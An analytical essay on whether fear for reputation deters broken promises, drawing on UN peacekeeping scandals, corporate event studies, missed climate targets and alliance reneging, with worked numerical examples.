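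The idea can still be tested. Even without measuring what a government loses by breaking a promise, researchers can check whether governments break more promises as they near the end of their time in office, or whether partners demand stricter terms after a breach. Companies are easier to study because share prices, sales and interest rates on loans give some indication of what a breach cost, though researchers still have to separate the effect of lost trust from fines and other losses.

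The same objection applies to Downs and Jones. They can explain distrust that stays within one field by saying that different shocks affect the other agreements, and distrust that spreads by saying that the shocks were similar after all. They admit that little is known about how closely the costs of different agreements move together. To refute their theory, someone would have to decide before a breach which agreements face similar shocks and how much the state values each one, and then see where the state's partners lose trust.

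## The view that fear for reputation leads to concealment and cosmetic reform

Guzman and his critics disagree about how much an organisation loses when it breaks its word, while Daugirdas focuses more on what organisations do to avoid that loss. They may keep their promises, but they may also hide a breach or announce a reform that changes very little. Guzman also recognises the temptation to hide breaches in his later book.

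Suppose an organisation's staff have broken one of its pledges. The organisation would lose 180 if this came out, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it will, so its expected loss is 108. Burying an internal report would cut the chance to 20 per cent and the expected loss to 36, a gain of 72. If the organisation depended twice as heavily on its reputation and would lose 360, it would have more reason to prevent breaches, but once one had happened, it would gain 144 by burying the report.

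Concern for reputation ought to restrain international organisations unusually well. They have little money or legal power, so they depend on persuading governments to trust them. Uber could make breaking local laws part of its business plan, but it is hard to imagine a UN agency doing the same. The word "reputation" appears eighteen times in the World Health Organization's code of ethics. Because the people these organisations harm can rarely sue them, reputation is also one of the few restraints they face.

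### Several reputations, several audiences, several places to put the blame

According to Daugirdas, an international organisation has separate reputations for obeying the law, behaving morally, getting results and knowing its subject. It also has a reputation for how it deals with its member states, which want it to cooperate but take its advice more seriously if it seems independent. These reputations often conflict. She mentions a head of the US Environmental Protection Agency who had to choose between missing a legal deadline for new standards and issuing them before the science was ready. The first would have damaged the agency's reputation for obeying the law, and the second its reputation for knowing its subject.

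An international organisation listens most closely to the audiences that supply what it needs. States that give the UN money and soldiers have influence similar to that of a company's large shareholders, while states that need its help have much less. As evidence grew that peacekeepers had brought cholera to Haiti, the Haitian government made a particular effort to shield the UN from criticism. Public anger can still matter if it makes governments less willing to fund the UN, but this effect is slow and uncertain.

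Blame can fall on one official, on an office, on the Secretariat (the UN's permanent staff, under the Secretary-General) or on the UN as a whole. An official who confronts a government over its soldiers' crimes may protect the UN's reputation but damage his own career.

An organisation that behaves badly may therefore care a great deal about its reputation, but with a different audience. This explanation is hard to disprove, because there are so many reputations and audiences that one can nearly always find some reputation that a decision protected. Brewster found the same weakness in Guzman's theory. Daugirdas partly overcomes it in her main case study, because officials told investigators which audience's reaction they had feared.

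### Reform on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea of decoupling in 1977. They noticed that organisations adopt many procedures to meet legal, professional or public expectations, whether or not the procedures help with the work. For example, a company may employ economists whose analyses nobody reads. The analyses reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they took the decision properly. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organisation can keep it on paper and carry on as before. An employer can adopt an equal opportunity hiring policy but collect no information about whether anybody follows it.

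Daugirdas links this to reputation through a study of corporate ethics programmes by Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran. Companies that adopted a programme in response to critical media attention were especially likely to choose policies that were easy to keep separate from their daily business. The researchers had expected this because managers in that position need to placate their critics, but may think that the criticism misses the company's real problems or conflicts with its goals. The finding is a correlation, and the companies that attracted criticism may have cared less about ethics to begin with. Even so, it suggests that a policy announced during a scandal deserves more suspicion than one adopted at other times.

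The World Bank's campaign against corruption shows that an organisation can spend money on a promise without changing its main business. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, promised to deal with "the cancer of corruption". Over the following year the Bank issued a new strategy, hired financial managers and procurement specialists, set up an investigative unit and a 24-hour hotline, and created a committee to punish companies and people guilty of bribery. But Catherine Weaver, in a book on the Bank that Daugirdas draws on, found much less evidence that its lending had changed.

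The Bank still rewarded its staff for making large loans quickly. Taking corruption seriously meant quarrelling with governments and perhaps cancelling their loans, or making smaller loans that needed far more staff time. Middle-income countries disliked the campaign and could borrow from private lenders instead. The Bank wanted to keep lending to them because the interest they paid made it less dependent on its member states. Its new offices and committees made it look as if it was keeping its promise, but the way it rewarded loan officers made this much less certain.

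### Ways to keep bad news inside

International organisations have unusual power to keep secrets. Treaties protect their premises and archives, so no outsider can enter without permission or legally force them to hand over a document. They also decide for themselves whether to investigate, and if they don't, they have fewer findings to hide. Companies lack these immunities, although some, including AI developers, control much of what outsiders can learn about their products.

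Organisations sometimes keep secrets to protect good relations with a government. In 2014 a former spokesperson for the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur accused it of under-reporting Sudanese government attacks on civilians and peacekeepers. A review ordered by the Secretary-General found five incidents that the mission had not fully reported even to UN headquarters. Hervé Ladsous, then head of UN peacekeeping, explained that a mission on bad terms with its host government may be unable to move around the country or get its equipment through customs. Officials also reportedly feared reprisals against the peacekeepers, so concern for reputation was only part of the reason for their silence.

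Leaks are one of the main checks on this secrecy, so the treatment of whistleblowers matters. A UN tribunal ruled that the UN had wrongly dismissed Madeleine Rees, a human rights official whose story inspired a character in the film *The Whistleblower*. Another ruling awarded $65,000 to James Wasserstrom, who said that the UN had forced him out of his job in Kosovo after he helped an internal corruption inquiry. Daugirdas warns that press accounts of retaliation often give only one side. International organisations have also strengthened their rules protecting whistleblowers. But because these organisations have immunity, an official who loses an internal case cannot take it to a national court.

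### The abuse allegations in the Central African Republic

In 2013 the UN Security Council authorised an African Union force and a French force, Sangaris, to help restore order in the Central African Republic. Neither was under UN command. In September 2014 a UN peacekeeping mission took over from the African force.

In May 2014, before that mission began, the head of a local charity told UN officials in Bangui, the capital, that foreign soldiers were sexually abusing children near a camp for displaced people. Renner Onana, who ran the UN's human rights section there, authorised an investigation. Over the next few weeks a human rights officer, Gallianne Palayret, and staff from the UN children's agency interviewed six boys aged eight to eleven. Three said that French soldiers had abused them in exchange for food and money, and others described abuse they had witnessed.

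Onana mentioned the allegations in two reports on broader subjects but did not raise the alarm, and nobody looked for the other victims the boys had described. An independent panel later examined his conduct and found two motives. He had told the head of the UN office that disclosure would seriously harm the mission and destroy local people's trust in the international forces. He also feared a quarrel with France. Two months earlier, Chadian soldiers in the African force had fired on a crowd, allegedly killing 24 people. The UN discussed the shooting publicly, and within a week Chad announced that it was withdrawing 800 troops.

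The allegations also reached the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in Geneva, which took no action, according to *The Guardian*'s later account. On 23 July Anders Kompass, a division director there, told French diplomats about the allegations, and a few days later he gave the diplomats Palayret's notes. France formally thanked him and sent investigators to Bangui, who did not interview any of the boys on that trip. The UN suspended Kompass and began disciplinary proceedings against him.

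*The Guardian* published the story on 29 April 2015 and presented Kompass as a whistleblower. Daugirdas doubts that this was a classic case of retaliation. Kompass had informed a government rather than the public, and some of his colleagues thought he had simply done his job. His superior, Zeid Ra'ad Al-Hussein, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, objected that the notes contained the children's names. He also suspected Kompass of trading information for support in winning a promotion. The UN's investigation cleared Kompass in January 2016, and he resigned that June. Whatever his superiors' motives, other officials had seen that the one who acted was investigated.

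Once the story was out, the UN acted much more forcefully. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, appointed the independent panel, which reported that the allegations had passed "from desk to desk, inbox to inbox". After further allegations, this time against the UN's own peacekeepers, Ban made the head of the mission, Babacar Gaye, resign in August 2015. In January 2016 the UN announced that it was sending home a contingent from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2272, its first specifically on sexual abuse by peacekeepers. It endorsed sending home whole units if their governments failed to investigate allegations and hold the perpetrators accountable. Daugirdas notes that the UN had never before expelled a contingent, or removed such a senior official, over sexual abuse.

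The expulsion also shows how far the UN would go to avoid offending a government. The UN had accepted the Congolese soldiers even though it had named their army in a report as one of the forces that raped children. It was short of soldiers, and the Security Council had asked it to take over as many of the African force's troops as possible. When the UN sent the contingent home, its spokesman at first blamed shortcomings in equipment, vetting and preparedness. It emerged later that the reason was the Congolese government's poor response to the abuse allegations. Ladsous kept the soldiers in the country for more than a month after the decision because he feared violence around an election.

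Concern for reputation encouraged secrecy while few people knew about the abuse, because officials could believe that silence protected the UN. Once the abuse was widely known, the same concern encouraged openness, because more secrecy risked another scandal. The UN began to include allegations against forces outside its command in its reports on children and armed conflict, and it set up a website that lists new allegations against its staff and peacekeepers in near real time.

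The UN even accepted blame that it could have disputed. French prosecutors, who had made little progress before the story appeared, claimed that the UN had held them up by refusing to lift Palayret's immunity. Daugirdas finds this unconvincing, because the prosecutors already had Palayret's notes, with the children's names and details that could help identify the soldiers. A UN spokesman rejected the claim at one press conference, but when the independent panel repeated the criticism, Ban did not contest it. This made the UN look worse to the public than it needed to, but avoided an argument with France, a permanent member of the Security Council. Daugirdas leaves open whether anyone planned this. French magistrates closed the case in January 2018 without a trial, citing insufficient evidence.

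### Why two decades of scandal had not been enough

Journalists and campaigners had been exposing sexual abuse by peacekeepers since the 1990s. Secretary-General Kofi Annan introduced the zero tolerance policy in 2003, after a leaked report described sexual exploitation in West African refugee camps. The political scientist Michael Lipson regards the policy as a deliberate substitute for real change. Daugirdas is more charitable, reasoning that it made sense for the UN to begin with its own officials because it had the most authority over them.

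The policy also prohibited abuse by peacekeepers, but the prohibition was not legally binding on them, because soldiers answer to their own governments and the UN had not asked those governments to agree to it. By 2009 the UN had written the policy into all its agreements with the countries that supplied troops. Forces outside UN command, such as the French one, remained exempt. This history supports Daugirdas's view that nobody can reliably tell whether a reform is cosmetic when it is announced. But the independent panel concluded in 2015 that the policy had had little effect.

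The UN cannot prosecute soldiers, and it depends for troops on the governments that can. When Daugirdas wrote, it paid those governments $1,410 a month per soldier, which was too little to cover a wealthy country's costs, and it could not find enough troops. Nigeria, Rwanda and India had threatened to withdraw theirs if the UN publicly named them over abuses. So although the public thought less of the UN after each scandal, the countries best placed to make it change did not want to be confronted. The scandals also did not threaten the UN's reputation for obeying the law, because it had no clear legal duty to prevent the abuse.

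It is hard to judge from the number of allegations whether the reforms of 2015 and 2016 have worked, because a rise may mean more abuse or more faith among victims in the complaints system. The UN has claimed credit both when the number fell and when it rose.

Claims by the mothers of peacekeepers' children give a better idea of whether victims get any redress. Xinhua's *UN adds new accountability measures as 500 peacekeeper paternity claims remain unresolved* (2026) reports that the UN has received about 800 claims for paternity or child support since 2006. Although the UN has become more open since 2015, about 500 of these claims remain unresolved, and in 400 of those nobody has yet established who the father is. Many of the claims may be old, so these figures do not show how often peacekeepers commit abuse now. In November 2026 the UN announced a public reporting tool to show which cases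 are moving and which have stalled.

The old conflict between finding troops and vetting them also persists. In July 2026 OHCHR (2026) issued a letter in which independent UN experts passed on allegations that Sri Lanka had not screened to UN standards the soldiers and police it was sending to fight gangs in Haiti. It had also allegedly failed to deal adequately with earlier abuses by its personnel, including sexual violence on foreign deployments. The planned contingent of 1,132 would make up about a fifth of the authorised strength of the force, which the Security Council had approved. The experts made no findings, but the choice resembles the one over the Congolese troops in 2014.

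### Cholera in Haiti

*Extracting Accountability* (Alston, 2018) recounts that the peacekeepers who brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 came from a part of Nepal known at the time to be infected. *How to Get Away with Cholera* (2016) puts the toll at nearly a million people ill and 8,500 dead, and accepts that the peacekeepers spread the disease unwittingly. According to *UN Accountability for Haiti's Cholera Epidemic*, a critical account, evidence of reckless waste disposal at a UN base soon emerged, and the UN responded by denying any role.

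Journalists and epidemiologists traced the outbreak to the peacekeepers, though the UN's reluctance to collect and share information slowed them down. Daugirdas (2019), in *Reputation and Accountability*, argues that reputation restrains organisations less while the facts are uncertain, and that international organisations can prolong the uncertainty because they control key information.

Even delaying a loss can be worthwhile. If each year's delay multiplies value by 0.9, as in the earlier example, putting off a loss of 180 for six years reduces its present value to about 96. The people in charge may also have left by then. Ban presented his new approach to the epidemic in December 2016, the last month of his term, and mentioned the UN's reputation three times in his report.

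His apology did not give individual victims a legal right to compensation. Kristen Boon, a law professor who replied to Daugirdas, explains that international organisations will acknowledge wrongdoing but take care not to create financial liabilities, according to Alter's summary in *Introduction to the Symposium on Kristina Daugirdas*. In 2017 the UN also expressed regret to Roma families it had housed in lead-contaminated camps in Kosovo, but offered them no compensation. If the UN became known for paying victims, more would come forward, and its member states would have to provide the money.

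### Making concealment harder and less attractive

Reputation works better when an organisation's audiences agree. In 2018 auditors found that Erik Solheim, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had repeatedly broken travel rules and spent half a million dollars on travel in less than two years. Several European governments threatened to stop funding the agency, Solheim lost the support of his own government in Norway, and he resigned. Removing him satisfied both the public and the agency's funders, and the UN lost no troops over it. Daugirdas expects such agreement to be rare.

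She therefore warns against simply telling organisations to worry more about their reputations. Besides encouraging them to hide things, this may make them too cautious. She cites a study by Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore of the UN Secretariat during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which about 800,000 people died. After a disastrous mission in Somalia, officials were desperate to avoid another failure, and in the first weeks of the killing they did not recommend intervention to the Security Council.

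She recommends making concealment harder and less attractive. In the earlier example, an organisation that conceals nothing expects to lose 108. Suppose an exposed cover-up adds to the loss of 180 from the breach itself. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, the organisation still expects to lose less by concealing unless the cover-up adds more than 360. If better protection for whistleblowers or an independent monitor raises the chance to 40 per cent, an extra loss of 90 is enough to remove the advantage of concealment. This suggests that public outrage at cover-ups will achieve little unless outsiders have a reasonable chance of discovering them.

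Daugirdas also wants the UN to judge governments by how they respond to allegations rather than by how many they receive. A government that fears a high total has a reason to discourage victims from reporting, whereas one that wants credit for its response has a reason to investigate. In 2017 the new Secretary-General, António Guterres, published examples of good practice and named the countries responsible. He left such examples out of the next year's report, which she considers a mistake. By October 2018 a hundred states had signed a voluntary compact with him against sexual abuse. She thinks that without an independent monitor the compact could become another cosmetic measure, because UN officials will be reluctant to confront a government that ignores it. She suggests making it legally binding, so that signatories who broke it would risk their reputations for obeying the law.

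Alter agrees that concern for reputation can lead to better conduct or to concealment. She concludes from the debate that law is a useful starting point but not a remedy. Nobody has settled who would prosecute offenders, and she is not sure that prosecutions would improve the UN's reputation.

Stephan, in another reply, doubts that observers try hard to find out what organisations do. If he is right, an organisation can get credit for an announcement and then ignore it. He would rather change the terms on which the UN gets its soldiers. It could recruit its own force, or pay a bonus to governments that train their troops properly, allow monitors to interview victims and report on prosecutions. Contributing countries would then lose money by protecting offenders, whatever the public thought of them. The idea is promising, but Stephan admits that nobody knows whether governments would accept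 these conditions or stop sending troops.

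## Whether markets punish companies that break their word

All three views depend on how much an organisation loses when a breach is exposed, but none gives an estimate. For listed companies, researchers can estimate the loss from the change in share price when investors learn of misconduct. But most of this research concerns companies that broke the law, and voluntary commitments differ from laws in ways that affect the result.

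### Separating lost trust from fines

An event study measures the unusual change in a share price around the day news breaks. Researchers estimate how the share normally moves with the market and treat any deviation as the effect of the news.

Suppose a company is worth 1,000, and its shares normally rise and fall in line with the market. One day a regulator announces that the company has cheated its customers and published false accounts, and its shares fall by 9 per cent while the market rises by 1 per cent. Relative to the market, the company has lost 10 per cent of its value, or 100. It has to pay a fine of 10 and compensation of 15. The false accounts had also inflated its value by 25, which investors would have taken off the price as soon as they saw correct figures. Subtracting these three amounts from 100 leaves 50, which researchers call the reputational loss.

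The 50 is a remainder, so it includes every cost that the researchers failed to subtract. If the company will spend 10 on lawyers, and the regulator has banned a product that would have earned it 20, only 20 of the 50 comes from lost trust. Alternatively, if investors feared a fine of 40 when the news broke, 30 of the 50 reflects fear of a fine that never came. Other bad news on the same day also inflates the remainder. The remainder can also be too small, for example if rumours had pushed the price down before the announcement.

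Brewster complains that scholars use reputation as an "error term", and the complaint is almost literally true of this method. But researchers can at least list the other costs and try to measure them.

### What false accounts cost

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 cases in which US federal authorities took action against a firm for misreporting its finances between 1978 and 2002. For the 384 firms with enough data, they added up the unusual share price changes on each day that news of the case came out, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. The average firm lost 38 per cent of its value over those days. Where they could identify the first sign of trouble, the shares fell by an average of 25 per cent that day.

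Together the 384 firms lost $152.5 billion. Fines and settlements with shareholders made up about 9 per cent of this, and the correction of inflated values about 25 per cent. Karpoff and his co-authors attribute the other two-thirds, about seven and a half times the legal penalties, to lost reputation.

They also give the result per dollar of false value. When the truth came out, a firm lost the dollar it had gained by lying, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. That left it $3.08 worse off than if it had been honest, while a firm that escaped detection kept its dollar. On those figures, lying loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds about one in four. The actual chance is unknown, because nobody knows how many false accounts never come to light. It might have been higher than one in four, since the number of enforcement actions was 40 per cent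 of the number of firms that corrected their published accounts.

There are several reasons to think that $2.71 overstates the loss of trust. Karpoff and colleagues include the cost of new financial controls and of managers' time spent on the investigation, neither of which comes from an audience treating the company worse. The first announcement also often contained other bad news. Platinum Software's shares, for example, fell by 64 per cent when it disclosed that it would have to correct its results and that four of its top officers were leaving. The sample may also contain too many extreme cases, because the regulator usually notices a company because of a conspicuous announcement.

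On the other hand, about half of the 384 firms collapsed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so their later losses went unmeasured. Even if the firms' unreported legal costs equalled all their fines and settlements, the remainder would still be more than half of the total loss. I would not rely much on the exact multiple, but a loss this large is hard to explain away.

The reputational loss varied widely between firms, and for 78 of them the calculation found none. It tended to be a larger share of the total at firms that spent money on research or had large intangible assets. The researchers take these as signs that a firm relies on understandings that no contract spells out. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this pattern, because such firms have the most to lose when people stop trusting their word.

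### A cleaner test in Britain

American cases are hard to interpret because the news comes out in stages, over more than four years on average. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, normally kept investigations secret until they were finished. It then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day. Shareholders rarely sued afterwards, so investors did not have to guess what later lawsuits would cost.

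The researchers began with 341 announcements by the FSA and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and early 2011. They dropped those about individuals and unlisted companies, which left 83. They then removed cases where the story had leaked, where the regulator had not fixed the compensation, or where other events could have moved the share price, which left 40.

In the three days around the announcement, these companies lost an average of 1.68 per cent of their value. Fines came to 0.15 per cent and compensation to 0.12 per cent, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41 per cent. Armour and colleagues describe this loss as nearly nine times the fines. It is about five times the fines and compensation combined.

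These ratios are high partly because the fines were small. HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, paid £100,000 in 2005 for failing to report transactions properly. If the regulator had doubled every fine and investors had trusted the companies just as much as they did, the ratios would have roughly halved. Whether the losses deter misconduct depends on how they compare with what the companies gained from it, which the British research does not estimate.

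The researchers checked whether the remainder was really lost profit from activities the companies now had to stop. If so, the shares should have fallen further when the misconduct had brought in sales, as with misleading advertisements, than when it had not, as with careless handling of customers' data. They found no such difference, but with only 26 cases they could have missed one.

### When the victims are not customers

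The electroplating example suggests that the reputational loss should be large when a company wrongs the people it deals with and small when it harms anyone else.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested whether companies that broke environmental laws suffered a reputational loss in the stock market. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. They knew the fine in 148 cases. The companies' market value fell by about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties, which left little or no separate reputational loss. Companies with larger penalties also lost more value, as one would expect if investors were estimating the legal cost.

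The British cases can be divided in the same way. Selling unsuitable mortgage policies wrongs customers, and withholding important news wrongs investors, but weak checks against money laundering harm people who have no dealings with the bank.

| Misconduct | Study | Cases | Reputational loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False accounts, US | Karpoff and colleagues (2008) | 384 | About 7.5 times fines and settlements |
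| Wrongs to customers or investors, UK | Armour and colleagues | 26 | 2.31% of company value, about 7.5 times fines and compensation |
| Wrongs to third parties, UK | Armour and colleagues | 14 | None detected |
| Environmental violations, US | Karpoff and colleagues (2005) | 478, with fines known for 148 | None detected beyond legal penalties |

In Britain, the regulator imposed slightly larger fines, relative to the size of the company, in third-party cases than for wrongs to customers and investors. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because third-party cases were less serious, although half of them concerned failures to report transactions, which few customers would worry about.

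A bigger problem is that there were only 14 cases. The margin of error is about two percentage points in either direction, so the researchers could easily have missed an average loss of 1 per cent. When they put back most of the cases they had excluded, they had 23 third-party cases and still found no loss.

The environmental result deserves more confidence because it is based on far more cases and has been replicated. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original finding and then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less after these than in the original study, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication was not fully independent.

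The calculation assumes that investors predict fines correctly on average. In an earlier version of this research, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) found that environmental penalties varied widely and were very hard to predict. The remainder for any one company therefore means little, but the average across companies is more reliable if the assumption holds.

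Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell on news that companies had harmed the environment and rose on news that they had helped it. In a master's thesis on US violations, Charfi also found significant falls, particularly when the penalties were high. These results don't necessarily contradict Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, who also found falls but attributed them to legal penalties rather than lost reputation. Charfi's result fits their explanation, since a larger fine makes a company's shares worth less. Flammer's finding about good news is harder to explain this way, because companies receive no equivalent legal reward for helping the environment. It suggests that investors see some commercial value in a green record, even if the falls after violations can't be used to measure how much.

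Customers may also be unable to switch suppliers. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024), a working paper, reports that electricity prices rose after power companies violated environmental rules, while the companies' operating income stayed the same. The companies seem to have passed the cost on to their customers, the people who would normally be expected to punish them. The 2026 version warns that this cost may fall on the households least able to afford higher bills.

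In a column for the economic policy site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the market will not add its own. This is sensible advice for illegal harm such as pollution, which regulators can fine even if the company keeps all its customers, but it does not help with voluntary commitments. A company that breaks a pledge to pollute less than the law allows pays no fine, and on this evidence the market will probably not penalise it either.

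### Climate targets that came due

Corporate climate targets are a direct test, because companies set them voluntarily, give a figure and a date, and mostly intend them to benefit people other than their customers. Jiang, Lu and colleagues followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020 (*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025).

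Of these companies, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 targets disappeared, meaning that the companies stopped reporting on them. (The news site Trellis reversed two of these figures and told its readers that only 88 companies had succeeded.)

The failure rate of 88 in 1,041, or about 8 per cent, counts every vanished target as one that did not fail. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that, of 117 vanished targets for a company's total emissions, 63 per cent would have been missed. If the same share of all 320 vanished targets would have been missed, the number of failures would rise to about 290, or 28 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the 117 may not be typical.

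Finnair, Finland's national airline, shows how a company can quietly drop a target. In 2017 it announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 per cent from the 2013 level. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target. It had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Dropping a target this way gives a company most of the benefits of openly abandoning it without the awkwardness of an announcement. A company may have innocent reasons to stop reporting on a target, such as a merger or a new way of counting emissions, but outsiders can't tell whether it does unless it explains.

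The companies that openly failed did not suffer much either. The press reported the failures of only three of the 88. On average, their share prices, the tone of their media coverage and their environmental scores from ratings agencies did not change significantly. Trellis reports that their shareholders did not put forward more resolutions and that none of the companies issued a press release about its failure.

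This roughly fits the third view. A company that stays silent about a missed target is protecting appearances, and it has little need to hide the failure if nobody is looking. If an audience could find out only through the press, the chance of discovery would be 3 in 88. The loss from discovery would then have to be more than about 1,470, rather than the 180 in the earlier example, to outweigh a gain of 50 from breaking a pledge. Some companies did admit failure in their sustainability reports, so anyone who read those had a higher chance of finding out.

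By contrast, media coverage became more favourable and environmental scores improved after companies announced their targets, according to a summary of the paper by Altiorem, an online research library. The NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses corporate climate plans, complains that the present system rewards ambition over action.

That is true of journalists and ratings agencies, but not obviously of investors. According to Altiorem, share prices did not change significantly when companies announced their targets. Investors apparently did not reward companies for making the promise or penalise them for breaking it. They may have regarded the targets as publicity from the start, in which case they learned nothing new when a company failed, as in Guzman's model.

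Ratings agencies that raised a company's score because of a target had a reason to lower it when the company missed the target. Because they did not lower it, a company could gain by promising an emissions cut it had no intention of making, and a company with a good score may have earned it by making promises.

### What would settle the question

Companies were not penalised for missing climate targets, either because people who would have punished them did not know or because people would not have cared. Publicity could make such pledges work in the first case but would achieve very little in the second. The press reported only three of the failures, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

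An event study is also poorly suited to a failure that nobody announces. It measures sudden changes in share price on the day news breaks, but a failure may appear only as a figure deep in a sustainability report and never make the news. If investors had learned about a failure gradually over a year, an event study would probably have missed their reaction.

A rule requiring companies to publish the result of every target on a fixed date would help with both problems. Researchers could compare the companies' share prices before and after that date, and see whether wider publicity led to larger losses. However, if share prices varied as much as they did in the fourteen British third-party cases, a study would need about 130 well-publicised failures to have a good chance of detecting an average loss of 1 per cent.

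Researchers would also have to separate the effect of a broken promise from the effect of poor performance. Suppose two airlines have the same emissions in 2030, but only one had promised to halve its emissions by then and failed. If both lose 2 per cent of their value when the figures are published, investors are reacting only to the emissions. Only a larger loss for the airline that made the promise would show that investors had punished it for breaking its word. Neither the research on environmental violations nor the research on climate targets makes this comparison.

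Share prices may not be the best measure of what a company loses by breaking a pledge. A pledge might matter a great deal to a company's staff, or to a government deciding whether to regulate it, without changing what investors expect the company to earn in the next few years. To find such effects, researchers would need to know whether companies that missed their targets found it harder to recruit, lost public contracts or faced stricter rules. They could also compare pledges that protect customers, such as a promise not to sell their data, with pledges that protect outsiders. If share prices fell as little after broken promises to customers as after missed climate targets, the large losses in the fraud cases would probably be due more to the discovery of fraud than to the broken promise.

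## Whether other states punish a broken promise

A state has no share price, so researchers have to measure any damage from a broken promise in other ways. Some have checked whether states that broke their word found it harder to get new agreements. Others have surveyed people on how they judge a state after it breaks a promise.

### Whether deserters find new allies

Much of the evidence concerns military alliances. These are treaties, but no court enforces them, and when a war starts it is fairly obvious which allies kept their promise.

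Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied pairs of states to test whether violating one alliance made a state less likely to form another under the same leader. He found that states that had honoured their alliances were more likely to find new partners. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, reached a similar conclusion with data from 1816 to 2000. However, Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, object that Gibler's models do not account for how power and democracy change the effect of a bad record. A state with a strong army may still be a useful ally even if it sometimes fails to send help.

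LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that when a state breaks a promise to an ally, the violation is more informative about that state if few others are breaking theirs. They therefore gave each state an unreliability score that counts a violation more heavily if violations were rare in the state's region at the time. Mali scored 6 for a single violation in 1960, while Malta scored 81 for a single violation in 1987.

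They used 4,794 observations, each covering one state in one year, to estimate how this score affected the chance of gaining a new alliance. Each extra point reduced the odds by about 1 per cent. The 75-point gap between Mali and Malta would therefore roughly halve the odds. The appendix to *How International Reputation Matters* rounds the estimate to two decimal places, so the unrounded estimate could imply a reduction of between about a third and two-thirds. A plain count of past violations was a much weaker predictor, and its effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the time since a state's last new alliance. This fits Guzman's model, in which a breach that everyone expected does little damage.

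Power mattered more than reliability. Major powers' odds of gaining an alliance in a given year were about four times those of other states. The worst record in the data is France's in 1966, with a score of 113. On the rounded estimate, even a major power with that record would have slightly better odds than a minor power with a clean record.

These results do not prove that partners were punishing anyone. A government that has lost interest in alliances may break the ones it has and not look for new ones, without any partner refusing it. The researchers' measure, a count of a state's own new alliances, also leaves out some possible losses. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (the article on security threats) lists rivals' arming, hostile alliances and the loss of informal cooperation.

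The count also doesn't show what terms a violator gets. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation Symmetry and Alliance Design*, comes closer to measuring the penalty. She found that states dealing with a previously unreliable ally write more precise treaties, tie them to other issues and set up more joint military institutions. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, found that unreliable states are more likely to join alliances with several members, where one desertion does less harm. States that sign a bilateral alliance with an unreliable state tend to sign more alliances with others as insurance.

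A state that breaks its word can therefore expect closer supervision and fewer offers, but probably not isolation. That is a fairly small deterrent for a government deciding whether to desert an ally in a war it might lose. It could matter more when a state has little to gain from breaking its promise.

### Whether foreign criticism reaches voters

Governments can also criticise an offender publicly and hope that its voters notice. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change relies heavily on this, because each country chooses its target for cutting emissions and faces no legal or economic penalty for missing it. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. Of these, 77 per cent supported naming and shaming, and 57 per cent expected it to have a substantial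 effect.

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested how American voters would react. In the first of four experiments, 2,884 adults read about a future in which the United States had joined the agreement and promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Some read that the government had then done nothing, others that it had passed laws that would cut emissions by 5 per cent, and the rest that it had passed laws that would cut them by the full 25. Half of all participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

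| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that kept its whole promise was only 9 points more popular than one that made a token effort. The difference rose to about 30 points if other countries criticised the token effort but not the kept promise. Criticism did not change approval of a government that had taken no action, probably because hardly anyone approved of it to begin with.

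The same figures suggest that criticising every government that falls short has a drawback. Without criticism, a 5 per cent cut made the government 47 points more popular than doing nothing did. When both were criticised, the difference was only 26 points. Criticism may therefore give governments more reason to comply fully, but less reason to make a partial cut when they cannot get the full one through their legislature.

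An apology also softened the effect. In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the government admitted that its critics were right and promised to do more. Criticism of the 5 per cent cut then lowered its approval by 8 points instead of 22. In the third, with 1,214 people, the government told other countries to stop meddling, and criticism still lowered its approval by 16 points. In the fourth, with 2,878 people, there was no clear difference between the effects of criticism from allies and from other countries. If a government can recover most of the approval it lost by promising to do better, criticism may lead to more promises rather than lower emissions. Tingley and Tomz did not test how often an apology would work.

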